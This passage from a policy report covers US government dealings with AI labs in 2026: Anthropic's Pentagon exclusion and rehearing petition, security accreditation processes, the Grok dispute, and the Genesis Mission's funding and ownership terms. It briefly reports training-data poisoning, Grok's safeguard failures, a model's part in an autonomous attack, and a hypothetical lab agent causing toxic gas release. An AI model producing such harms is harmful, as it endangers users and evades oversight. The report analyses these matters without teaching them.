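The ruling can also be read more narrowly. Katsas relied on a rejected contract term, several actual refusals and a dispute about a live operation. Without such a history, a later court could decide that routine updates or an agreed usage limit do not justify an exclusion. A lab could strengthen its case by giving notice of each new version, allowing time for tests and keeping the old version available. But a lab that refuses a Pentagon demand to remove a usage limit would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

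Anthropic could lose far more than the roughly $2 million the Pentagon committed to it at signing in 2025. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100%. The company's estimates include the wider bans that Lin blocked, so the surviving exclusion should cost less. Even so, a lab that could easily afford to lose a Pentagon award might give up a limit on how its models are used to avoid exclusion.

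An exclusion can lead companies to drop a supplier even where the law doesn't require it. Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it cheaper to stop using Claude altogether than to prove that it isn't used in any military work.

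Excluding a supplier gives the government no control over its model, and some officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. If so, one part of the Pentagon was adopting a new Anthropic model while the department was removing the company's products as a security risk.

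### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, wrongly excused the missing notice, denied the company due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

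The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse forecasts that the full court will take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases is a small sample, but the conflict with the California court's findings gives the judges another reason to take this one. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the exclusion, which the panel refused to suspend in April.

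The result would also depend on which argument succeeded. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the technology company Hesai notice before labeling it a Chinese military company. That precedent helps Anthropic's due process claim, but the judges left Hesai's label in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon, so Anthropic could win on the same ground and remain excluded while officials repeat the process. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of the statute, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it would need evidence of intended subversion to exclude Anthropic under Section 4713.

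## Security accreditation as a means of state control

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it had to remove Claude from classified networks where officials had already approved its use. That approval was a form of accreditation, a formal decision that a system, a building or a person is secure enough to handle government information of a given sensitivity. For a computer system, this is usually an authorization to operate, in which a senior official signs a document accepting the security risk of running the system on a government network.

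Accreditation differs from a contract award, which commits the government to buy something, and from a safety test, which examines how a model behaves. A company can have one without the others. Reflection signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks before it had released any model, so the agreement cannot have depended on testing a released one. Under the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies, an official still has to authorize each system that runs on those networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) nevertheless used the word "clears" for the agreements, and WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) called all eight companies certified.

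Accreditation looks like a strong way for the government to control AI labs because agencies need an accrediting official's signature. How strong it is depends on what officials examine and how willing they are to refuse.

### From a lab to a government network

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out a seven-step process that agencies follow. An agency that wants a chatbot to summarize case files first prepares by naming the responsible officials and deciding how much risk it will tolerate. It categorizes the system by the harm that would follow if someone leaked the files, altered them or made them unavailable. It selects security controls to match, such as limits on who can log in, and implements them. An assessor checks whether the controls work. The authorizing official then decides whether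 to accept the remaining risk, and the agency monitors the system from then on.

The authorizing official can reject a system or approve it with conditions and an end date. The agency does not have to build every control itself, because a system can inherit controls from its host. For example, a chatbot in a commercial cloud inherits the guards and locks at the cloud company's data center.

Civilian agencies share much of this work through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the GSA runs. FedRAMP reviews a cloud service once, and agencies reuse the results. In 2026 it replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D and added an entry-level Class A. It also began calling its own decision a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Dan Chandler, a FedRAMP engineer quoted by Secureframe, a compliance company, said a certification is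 "not a blanket approval". Each agency still has to decide whether the service suits its needs.

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The May 2026 agreements also mention Level 7, a label for more highly classified networks.

A lab whose staff handle classified material also needs clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks a company for foreign ownership or influence and vets its senior managers before clearing it for classified work. A lab cannot apply on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

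| What needs approval | Who signs | What the approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's system | The agency's authorizing official | The agency may run the system |
| A civilian cloud service | FedRAMP | Agencies may reuse the security review |
| A cloud service for the military, up to secret | The Defense Information Systems Agency | Military offices may build systems on the service |
| A military system that uses the service | The authorizing official for that system | The system may run on its network |
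| A system on a top-secret network | An authorizing official at the intelligence agency or military organization responsible | The system may run on that network |
| A lab as a company | DCSA | The lab may take on classified work |
| A lab's employee | Usually DCSA | The employee may see classified material that the job requires |

None of these officials signs for the model's behavior as such.

### What the reviewers examine

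A security review of an AI service mostly covers the equipment and software around the model. Reviewers ask where the service runs, who can get into it, whether it logs what users do, and how quickly the provider patches known flaws.

To qualify for FedRAMP's fast route for AI, a chatbot provider had to offer single sign-on and give users different permissions according to their roles (FedRAMP, 2025). It had to guarantee that model information learned from a customer's data would not leave that customer's environment without permission. It also had to be on a GSA purchasing schedule and show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers.

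The criteria do not cover whether the model deceives users, makes mistakes or refuses instructions. A chatbot could meet all of them even if it invented a diagnosis while summarizing a case file, as long as only authorized staff could read the summary.

A model's behavior becomes a security issue when an attacker can change it. In data poisoning, someone plants false or biased material in the training data to make the model give wrong answers. A security reviewer would treat that as tampering, but might have no reason to look for the same wrong answers if they came from ordinary training. The agency may test behavior separately, but an authorization to operate does not prove that it did.

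### Faster approval since 2025

In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots for federal workers (GSA, 2025). These services used FedRAMP 20x, a faster process in which providers show measurable security results instead of written descriptions. A provider no longer needs an agency sponsor, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025).

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to get a low-level authorization by early November. At the end of December, the GSA still expected the first three AI approvals in January 2026. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level authorization, about eight months after FedRAMP opened the fast route. A long government shutdown had delayed the start of the program's second phase.

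By November 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company with a Class C certification under the full new rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certification. Nearly 100 more products were going through certification, including some from Anthropic, which can still sell to civilian agencies.

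In February 2026 FedRAMP also said that providers would no longer have to ask permission to improve an approved service "just because they have a government customer". The old requirement had been one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their products, according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026). FedRAMP gave up some of this influence over what companies built so that agencies could get new features sooner.

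FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) allows a provider to add a model to an approved AI service and notify its customers up to 10 business days after it has finished, provided the new model does not expose federal data to new services. A provider that wants to start training on federal data must give at least 30 business days' notice. The provider decides how to categorize each change, although FedRAMP can inspect its records. FedRAMP can also require advance approval as part of a formal corrective plan or other agreement.

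In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to government agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had played a part in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The approval covered the service, and the attack did not stop OpenAI from adding the new models to it, though OpenAI may have given agencies other evidence that the models were safe.

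The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Hegseth issued a strategy memo ordering officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also named authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, and told officials to make it easier for one part of the Pentagon to accept another's authorization. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said of such obstacles that "we are blowing up these barriers". He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

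### AI security rules in the defense acts

Hegseth's board cannot waive statutory requirements, so they are harder to remove. Congress added several in the defense authorization act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 calls for a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security and a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the framework must address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

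Section 1513 could require AI labs that now rely on a cloud company's accreditation to secure their own offices, training data and weights to a government standard. The Pentagon must write the section's framework into its contract rules and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The rules will cover contractors that develop AI for the Pentagon as well as those that host it. The Pentagon has some discretion over how strict to be, because the act tells it to weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits.

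A related provision, Section 6601, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, Lawfare reported. All these provisions mainly address attackers. They could make it harder for a spy to steal or corrupt a model, but would not necessarily reveal that an intact model gives bad advice.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI says the systems that agencies adopt should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing these systems. Those methods could make a model's behavior part of the approval process. But officials may classify the methods, in which case outsiders would not know what tests a model had to pass.

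The House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee tried to combine speed and security in its draft for *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would create a framework for putting AI systems on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their becoming publicly available. The framework would include adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. It would also let officials reuse documents from earlier authorizations. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the proposal could change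 or disappear.

### The argument for control

The argument that accreditation gives the state control depends on three claims: that labs cannot sell to agencies without approval, that they want to make those sales, and that officials can attach conditions unrelated to security. If all three are true, an official whose formal job is to check passwords and encryption could also influence how a lab trains its models.

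Labs want government business enough to have spent months obtaining certifications and to have offered products to agencies for $1 or less. But the Pentagon provides only a small part of their revenue, and Anthropic gave up its military work to keep two limits on Claude's use. Officials can probably use access to this market to get a lab to change its hosting or logging, but they are less likely to get it to change its main commercial model.

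The claim about conditions is weaker. An authorizing official can attach terms to an approval, but those terms are supposed to address risks to the system and its information. FedRAMP discourages agencies from adding even ordinary security requirements. In a preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bars agencies from placing extra ones on a certified service unless the agency's head or someone acting for the head finds a demonstrable need.

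Hegseth mostly used purchasing rules to make demands of AI labs that went beyond security. He put "any lawful use" into contracts and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a criterion for buying models. An official could still delay a security approval to pressure a lab, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from caution. But a contract is a more direct way to make such demands, and it gives both sides written terms.

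Accreditation gives the government more control over who can monitor or stop a running model. A system on a classified network is cut off from the lab's ordinary servers, and only people with clearances can work on it. An authorizing official could refuse to accredit any system the lab can reach remotely, which would help enforce the June memorandum's rule against companies disabling AI systems.

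The government can suspend or revoke the security clearances of the OpenAI staff who are supposed to check how the military uses the company's models, so one of OpenAI's main safeguards against misuse by the Pentagon depends partly on the Pentagon's permission. This power can limit what OpenAI learns about how its models are used, but it doesn't let officials choose what the company trains.

### Claude on other companies' systems

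A lab may not need security approval of its own to get onto classified networks. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Palantir's system ran on Amazon's cloud and was already accredited at Impact Level 6, so Anthropic could reach secret-level users without building an accredited cloud itself.

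Officials still had some control because they could refuse a particular version of Claude. But Palantir and Amazon had done much of the work that accreditation requires. Withdrawing approval from the whole Palantir system to put pressure on Anthropic would also have cut off everyone who used the system for other purposes. Officials could have used the same power more precisely by ordering Palantir to remove only Claude.

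Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance did not protect it when the contract dispute began. The Pentagon forced Claude out by designating the company, not by finding that the systems hosting Claude had failed a security review. WinBuzzer reported in early May 2026 that Palantir had removed Claude from the Pentagon's platforms. The removal may have been partial, since about a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved to other suppliers in September.

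### The dispute over Grok

Grok's case raises doubts about whether officials will refuse a product that their superiors want. News of xAI's deal to put Grok on classified systems appeared on February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. The Pentagon was then close to losing Claude, so it had good reason to want another model on those networks.

Four days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that government experts had objected to Grok. Warren (2026) summarized the reports in a March letter to Hegseth. A classified NSA review reportedly found security concerns with Grok that other models did not have. The GSA had also raised concerns. People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and reportedly resigned partly because he believed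 safety had become an afterthought.

Some of these objections came from inside the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and employed the official who resigned. Under the federal framework, assessors report risks and an authorizing official decides whether the benefits justify them. This makes one person accountable for the decision, but it also means that a critical review cannot by itself keep a model off a network.

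The complaints also differ in how much they bear on accreditation. Data poisoning is clearly a security matter. Warren also cited hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had turned up on Google. That would worry any security reviewer, but a leak from a consumer service is weak evidence about a copy of Grok on an isolated military network. Her letter mentioned an estimate that Grok had produced more than 3 million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. That is a grave failure of the model's safeguards, but a reviewer who looked only at hosting and access might never consider it.

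Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems that the NSA and GSA found, and whether it had tested Grok at all. The public record does not answer either question, or show who approved Grok and on what conditions. The Pentagon may have required changes in secret. In July, Warren was still complaining that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards on military AI. The Pentagon had already included xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in the May agreements, and it added Grok to GenAI.mil at the end of August.

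Without those details, it is unclear whether the Pentagon ignored its reviewers, but reported objections from the government's own security experts did not keep a product the government wanted out for long.

### Approval times and new models

Even if an official is willing to refuse accreditation, the model may change before the review is over. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 a year later. If it skipped no numbers, it released a new version about every two months.

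| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| First certification of any kind under the full FedRAMP 20x rules | More than 17 months after FedRAMP announced 20x |
| Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise | About 8 months after the AI fast route opened |
| Hegseth's target for giving the military a new model | Within 30 days of public release |
| Notice to agencies of a model added to a certified service | Up to 10 business days after the change |

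The Pentagon's approval times are harder to establish. *Pentagon Signs AI Deals with 8 Tech Firms, Excludes Anthropic*, an unsigned web page, says that bringing a company onto the classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18, but gives little evidence for those figures. If they are roughly right, OpenAI could have released nine versions during the old process, but only one or two during the new one.

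A slow review also creates security risks, because the military may have to keep using an older model with known weaknesses. FedRAMP deals with this by approving the service and letting the provider change the models inside it, while Hegseth wants Pentagon officials to approve new models faster. Under FedRAMP, an agency may learn of a new model two weeks after its staff start using it. Hegseth's deadline allows testing before the model arrives, but testers have at most 30 days to find a rare fault, and their superiors have told them that delay is the greater danger.

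## The Genesis Mission: who directs, who pays, who owns the results

The Pentagon pays for access to the labs' models, but in the Genesis Mission, AI labs and chipmakers donate much of their technology. The Energy Department supplies scientific problems, data and supercomputers, so federal officials can choose what the researchers work on. However, they have few rights over the commercial models the researchers use.

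### What Trump ordered

On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to train scientific foundation models on the government's research data, which he called the world's largest collection of its kind. A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. A scientific one might learn from protein structures or fusion experiments instead of web pages. The department must also build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

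Two officials share leadership of the Genesis Mission, according to the Federal Register. Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the program within the Energy Department. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Wright can delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, now directs the mission.

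The order set Wright five deadlines in the first nine months.

| Day | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources that agencies and companies can offer |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Choose a first set of data and models, and plan how to add more datasets |
| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
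| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission on February 12, according to Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). By November there were 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

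Trump set the mission's deadlines by executive order, but only Congress can provide the money to meet them. The order makes the work "subject to available appropriations", so the mission began without a budget of its own.

### How the platform should work

The order calls the mission's shared infrastructure the American Science and Security Platform. It should give researchers one secure way to reach the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services, public and private datasets, AI models and automated laboratories.

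A chemist looking for a cheaper way to extract rare-earth elements might start with decades of measurements from federal research. A model trained on those measurements proposes new molecules, and a supercomputer simulates the most promising ones. A robotic laboratory then makes and tests a few. An AI agent moves the work from one step to the next and adds the results to the dataset, which should improve the model's next proposals.

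In slides from March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) divided the construction among the American Science Cloud, the Transformational AI Models Consortium and teams funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration. The models consortium has teams for data preparation, model evaluation, agent building, "Safety and Security" and "AI Self Improvement". The department may add successful models from its research awards to the American Science Cloud, according to its listing for *The Genesis Mission*.

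Officials presented the platform at a summit on July 22, a month before the 270-day deadline. That day, the department promised its first award winners access to agent software, companies' models and supercomputers through the platform. The department also brought its first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in under a year. The officials' long-term goal is an "Internet for Science" that connects instruments, computers and datasets, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an account by the consultancy Everglade. They compare it to ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which grew from four sites in 1969 to more than 111 in 1977.

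These steps suggest that parts of the platform work, but the order required little. Wright only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability. The order does not define that term, so a system that researchers could log in to might qualify even if it led to no discoveries. Much of the data is also not ready. Gil said in November 2026 that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

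### How companies take part

The 24 memoranda of understanding from December 2025 were mainly statements of intent. In February 2026 the Department of Energy added a membership body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, which helps companies, universities and national laboratories find partners. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research institute RTI International, administers the consortium. Members join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). They sign separate project agreements to use shared data, computers or facilities. Membership grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

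Companies have a firmer role in the department's main call for proposals, which opened in March 2026. The call offers two sizes of award, described in the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). A small team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI improves a particular piece of research. It must include at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or other institutions. A large team gets an estimated $6 million to $15 million over three years and must include both a national laboratory and a company. The company can join without taking federal money, but it has to contribute ideas, so donating computing credits is not enough.

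Companies were the largest group in the first 278 projects, making up 157 of the 342 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But they led only 19 projects, while universities led 168 and national laboratories led 87. The department expects companies to receive up to about 20% of the requested budgets. Companies that take federal money must pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research and at least half the cost of demonstrating a technology.

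### What the figures count

Officials and reporters have used several totals for the Genesis Mission, and they cannot simply be added together.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | December 2025 | AI-for-science awards, largely to national laboratories |
| $293 million | March 2026 | Energy Department money for one call for proposals |
| 278 projects | July 2026 | Teams the department selected for award negotiations |
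| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies |
| 297 projects | October 2026 | The department's total for the first year |
| $2.4 billion | October 2026 | AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners |

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the $320 million came before the call and included $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory.

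The projects announced so far appear to cost more than the $293 million call provides. The 278 projects selected in July included one nuclear energy project worth $60 million over three years. Even if every other team received the $500,000 minimum, the July projects would cost almost $200 million. In October the Department of Energy announced another 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones, raising the minimum total to about $360 million. Most likely, the figures for large projects cover three years, while the call's total covers only money that Congress had already approved. The department says funding for later years depends on future appropriations.

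The project counts may include teams that never receive funding. The department warned in July that selecting a team did not commit it to fund that team, and that it could cancel negotiations for any reason. The department's total of 297 projects is also one more than the sum of July's 278 and October's 18.

The $5 billion is a much broader figure, which *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) attributes to more than 15 agencies. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and the White House said it would pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion therefore seems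 to reflect a choice about how to spend science budgets rather than an increase in them.

In its *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cited more than $1.2 billion in funding "aligned to" its challenge areas, including money it had already obligated in fiscal 2026. If other agencies counted this broadly, the $5 billion includes research that would have gone ahead without Genesis.

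Some coverage conflated the figures. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) described the $5 billion as supporting 278 projects. That would average $18 million per project, but most of the teams were due to receive less than $1 million.

### Why $2.4 billion in credits is not $2.4 billion in cash

Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the October total, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, Wilkinson reported. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, together pledged about $700 million. By late November the companies' total had reached $2.5 billion.

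A computing credit lets a researcher use a company's product up to a stated value. Suppose an AI lab gives a research team credits worth $1 million at list price, and providing that much computing costs the lab $300,000. The lab announces a $1 million gift but gives up much less, unless the team would otherwise have paid full price. If the team uses half the credits, the lab spends only $150,000. The team can't use the credits to pay a graduate student, repair a telescope or buy a competitor's model.

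The credits may still be very useful, since a university group might never be able to afford that much computing. But their value to science depends on how many of the credits researchers use and what those researchers would have bought with cash instead. The department does not let applicants for individual projects value donated property above its fair market value. The rule applies to companies' contributions to those projects but not to their pledges to the consortium.

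Companies may also earn revenue from their contributions later. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta of Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, who described the contributions as an investment after which "the revenue will flow". In July, Google announced $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units in which labs charge for the text a model reads and writes. A scientist who spends a year building software around one lab's model has good reason to keep paying for it after the credits run out. The donated tools could then become a regular cost to the government's research budget.

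### The dispute over diverted research funds

Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that he had spent months asking Congress for more. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The two figures cover different parts of the department, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the cut. Congress has not agreed on a final amount, and the stopgap law that funds the department expires on December 11.

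Meanwhile, critics say the department has taken money from other research. Two April 2026 posts on the blog of Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, give figures. Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had kept funding for the department's Office of Science roughly steady. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, claimed that the department was moving nearly 10% of that office's $8.4 billion budget.

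Griffin's figure looks too high. Ten percent would be about $840 million, while the $293 million call and the earlier $320 million in awards total about $613 million. Several other offices also took part in the call, and some of its money came from earlier years.

The underlying complaint is more plausible. The department said the call used money from its current and earlier budgets, and the order provided no extra money. If the Office of Science's budget was roughly flat, new spending on Genesis probably left less for other work. That does not show that nuclear physics lost a third of its funding, or that Genesis was the reason.

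Gil disputed the reports in a November interview with Zhang. His requests to Congress are consistent with his wanting Genesis to add to existing research, but they do not show what the department did with its 2026 budget.

The dispute may partly be about what counts as diversion. Some Genesis awards support traditional fields, including a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project on particle physics calculations and one led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on particle accelerators, so a defender of the program can argue that physicists are still getting the money. But a group that needs several years of support for a detector or a doctoral student cannot easily replace it with a nine-month award to test an AI method. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, argued that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for other agencies'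 work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

### Who owns the results

Trump left the ownership of Genesis inventions undecided in the order. He told Wright to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

Who owns the results of the research awards depends on the agreement with each team. The Department of Energy uses other transaction agreements, which allow it to claim "significant rights" over new intellectual property, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

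The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* contains two versions of the patent terms. One follows a standard federal clause that lets the inventor's organization keep title and gives the government a license to use the invention. The data terms also come in two versions, "open" and "proprietary".

National laboratories have to pass the data terms on to their partners. A July 2026 clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the agreement for running the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, requires Fermilab to include the Genesis terms in its subaward agreements, so the terms also apply to subawardee companies that have no direct agreement with the department.

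These terms mainly cover what a project produces, not the commercial models that a company brings to it. If a team uses an AI lab's model to design a reactor magnet, the award agreement determines who owns the design and who may use the test data. The lab still owns the model and may retire it a year later. The team would then have to find out whether its method works with another model.

The department may also build models of its own. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on developing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A national laboratory could keep the same version of such a model for years and retrain it without asking a supplier. This would be an exception to the lab-led approach, but asking for advice is an early step.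 A specialized scientific model also would not necessarily compete with the companies' best general models.

### Who can direct or stop the work

Federal officials largely control the direction of the research. They choose the challenges, review the proposals and decide after about six months whether a small team can compete for a larger award. They expect only a small fraction of these teams to advance. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees override peer reviewers on federal science grants, which could give the appointees more influence. Kratsios defended the change as a way to get more ambitious proposals and said that National Science Foundation awards would still depend on merit.

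None of this lets officials decide what OpenAI or Google trains next. The department also buys too little from them to have much influence as a customer, because it receives much of their technology free. It may become dependent on its donors, since a company can decline to renew its credits.

The department's data gives it a better bargaining position. An AI lab can raise money from many investors, but may have nowhere else to get decades of records from nuclear and fusion research. The order requires strict controls on outsiders' access to federal data and directs Wright to write standard agreements for using data and sharing models. Officials could use these agreements to forbid a lab from training its commercial products on the data, or to require test results in exchange for access, though the order doesn't mandate either condition.

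The order also does not specify what researchers may do with the companies' models. Unless an agreement sets other terms, each company's ordinary usage limits would presumably apply, along with the rules of the national laboratory where the work takes place.

Either side can stop cooperating, but one department's decisions do not bind the whole government. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems, but that exclusion does not cover civilian agencies, so Anthropic could still join the October pledge less than two weeks later.

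### Security rules and safety tests

The order sets detailed security requirements. Wright must run the platform under federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, and set "the highest standards of vetting" for outside users. Companies that get access to federal data, models or computers must also follow privacy and export rules. According to an AI-generated webinar summary posted by MIT (2026), award applicants disclose their foreign connections, and the department reviews every award for research and economic security.

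The word "safety" does not appear in the order. Trump did not require AI labs to test their models before researchers use them on the platform, or to tell the department about dangerous abilities they find. Wright must report to the president each year on the platform's progress, users, scientific results and partnerships, but the order does not require him to list accidents or model failures.

Vetting users reduces the risk that a spy or criminal will misuse the platform. It does less to prevent mistakes by the AI itself, which could cause physical harm in an automated laboratory. For example, an agent might direct a robot to heat a mixture that gives off a toxic gas. Existing laboratory safety rules still apply, and the department's teams are working on safety and on ways to evaluate models. But the department or a national laboratory would have to write a requirement into an agreement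 to make an AI lab test its model for that kind of error.

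## National laboratories as customers, hosts and testers

A national laboratory can deal with an AI lab in three ways. As a customer, it buys or receives access to a model for its staff. As a host, it runs a company's model or machine on a federal site. As a tester, it looks for dangerous abilities in a model, using knowledge that the company lacks. Press releases tend to call all of these "partnership", and one laboratory may have several of these roles with the same company.

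Most of the contracts are unpublished, so the table shows what follows from where each model runs. A contract could change some of it.

| Role | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of an online service | The AI lab or its cloud company | The laboratory's staff, and the AI lab as far as the contract allows | Either side |
| Host of a model on a classified machine | The AI lab owns them, but a copy sits on the government's machine | People with clearances | The laboratory at any time, the AI lab mainly by withholding new versions |
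| Landlord of a private data center | The AI lab | The AI lab and its customers | Landlord or tenant, on the terms of the lease |
| Tester | The AI lab owns them, but the government tests a copy in its own secure cloud | Government testers, who pass on what secrecy rules allow | Either side |

### Claude at Livermore

In July 2025 Anthropic extended Claude for Enterprise, its service for large organizations, to all of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. About 10,000 staff could use it for work on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials. The expansion followed a pilot and a March event for thousands of the laboratory's scientists, according to FedScoop. A service accredited at FedRAMP's high level was to follow. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so the service was not for classified weapons information, even in deterrence work.

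Apart from the Pentagon award, the only federal contract with Anthropic on the government's spending website was a State Department award of $18,960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Livermore's purchase isn't listed, probably because the contractor that runs the laboratory buys its own software. Outsiders therefore can't check what the laboratory pays, or what Anthropic is allowed to do with prompts from the laboratory's scientists.

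A customer can also lose a model because of a dispute it has no part in. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30. Any laboratory relying on either model through Anthropic's online service would have lost access for 18 days.

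### OpenAI's model on a Los Alamos supercomputer

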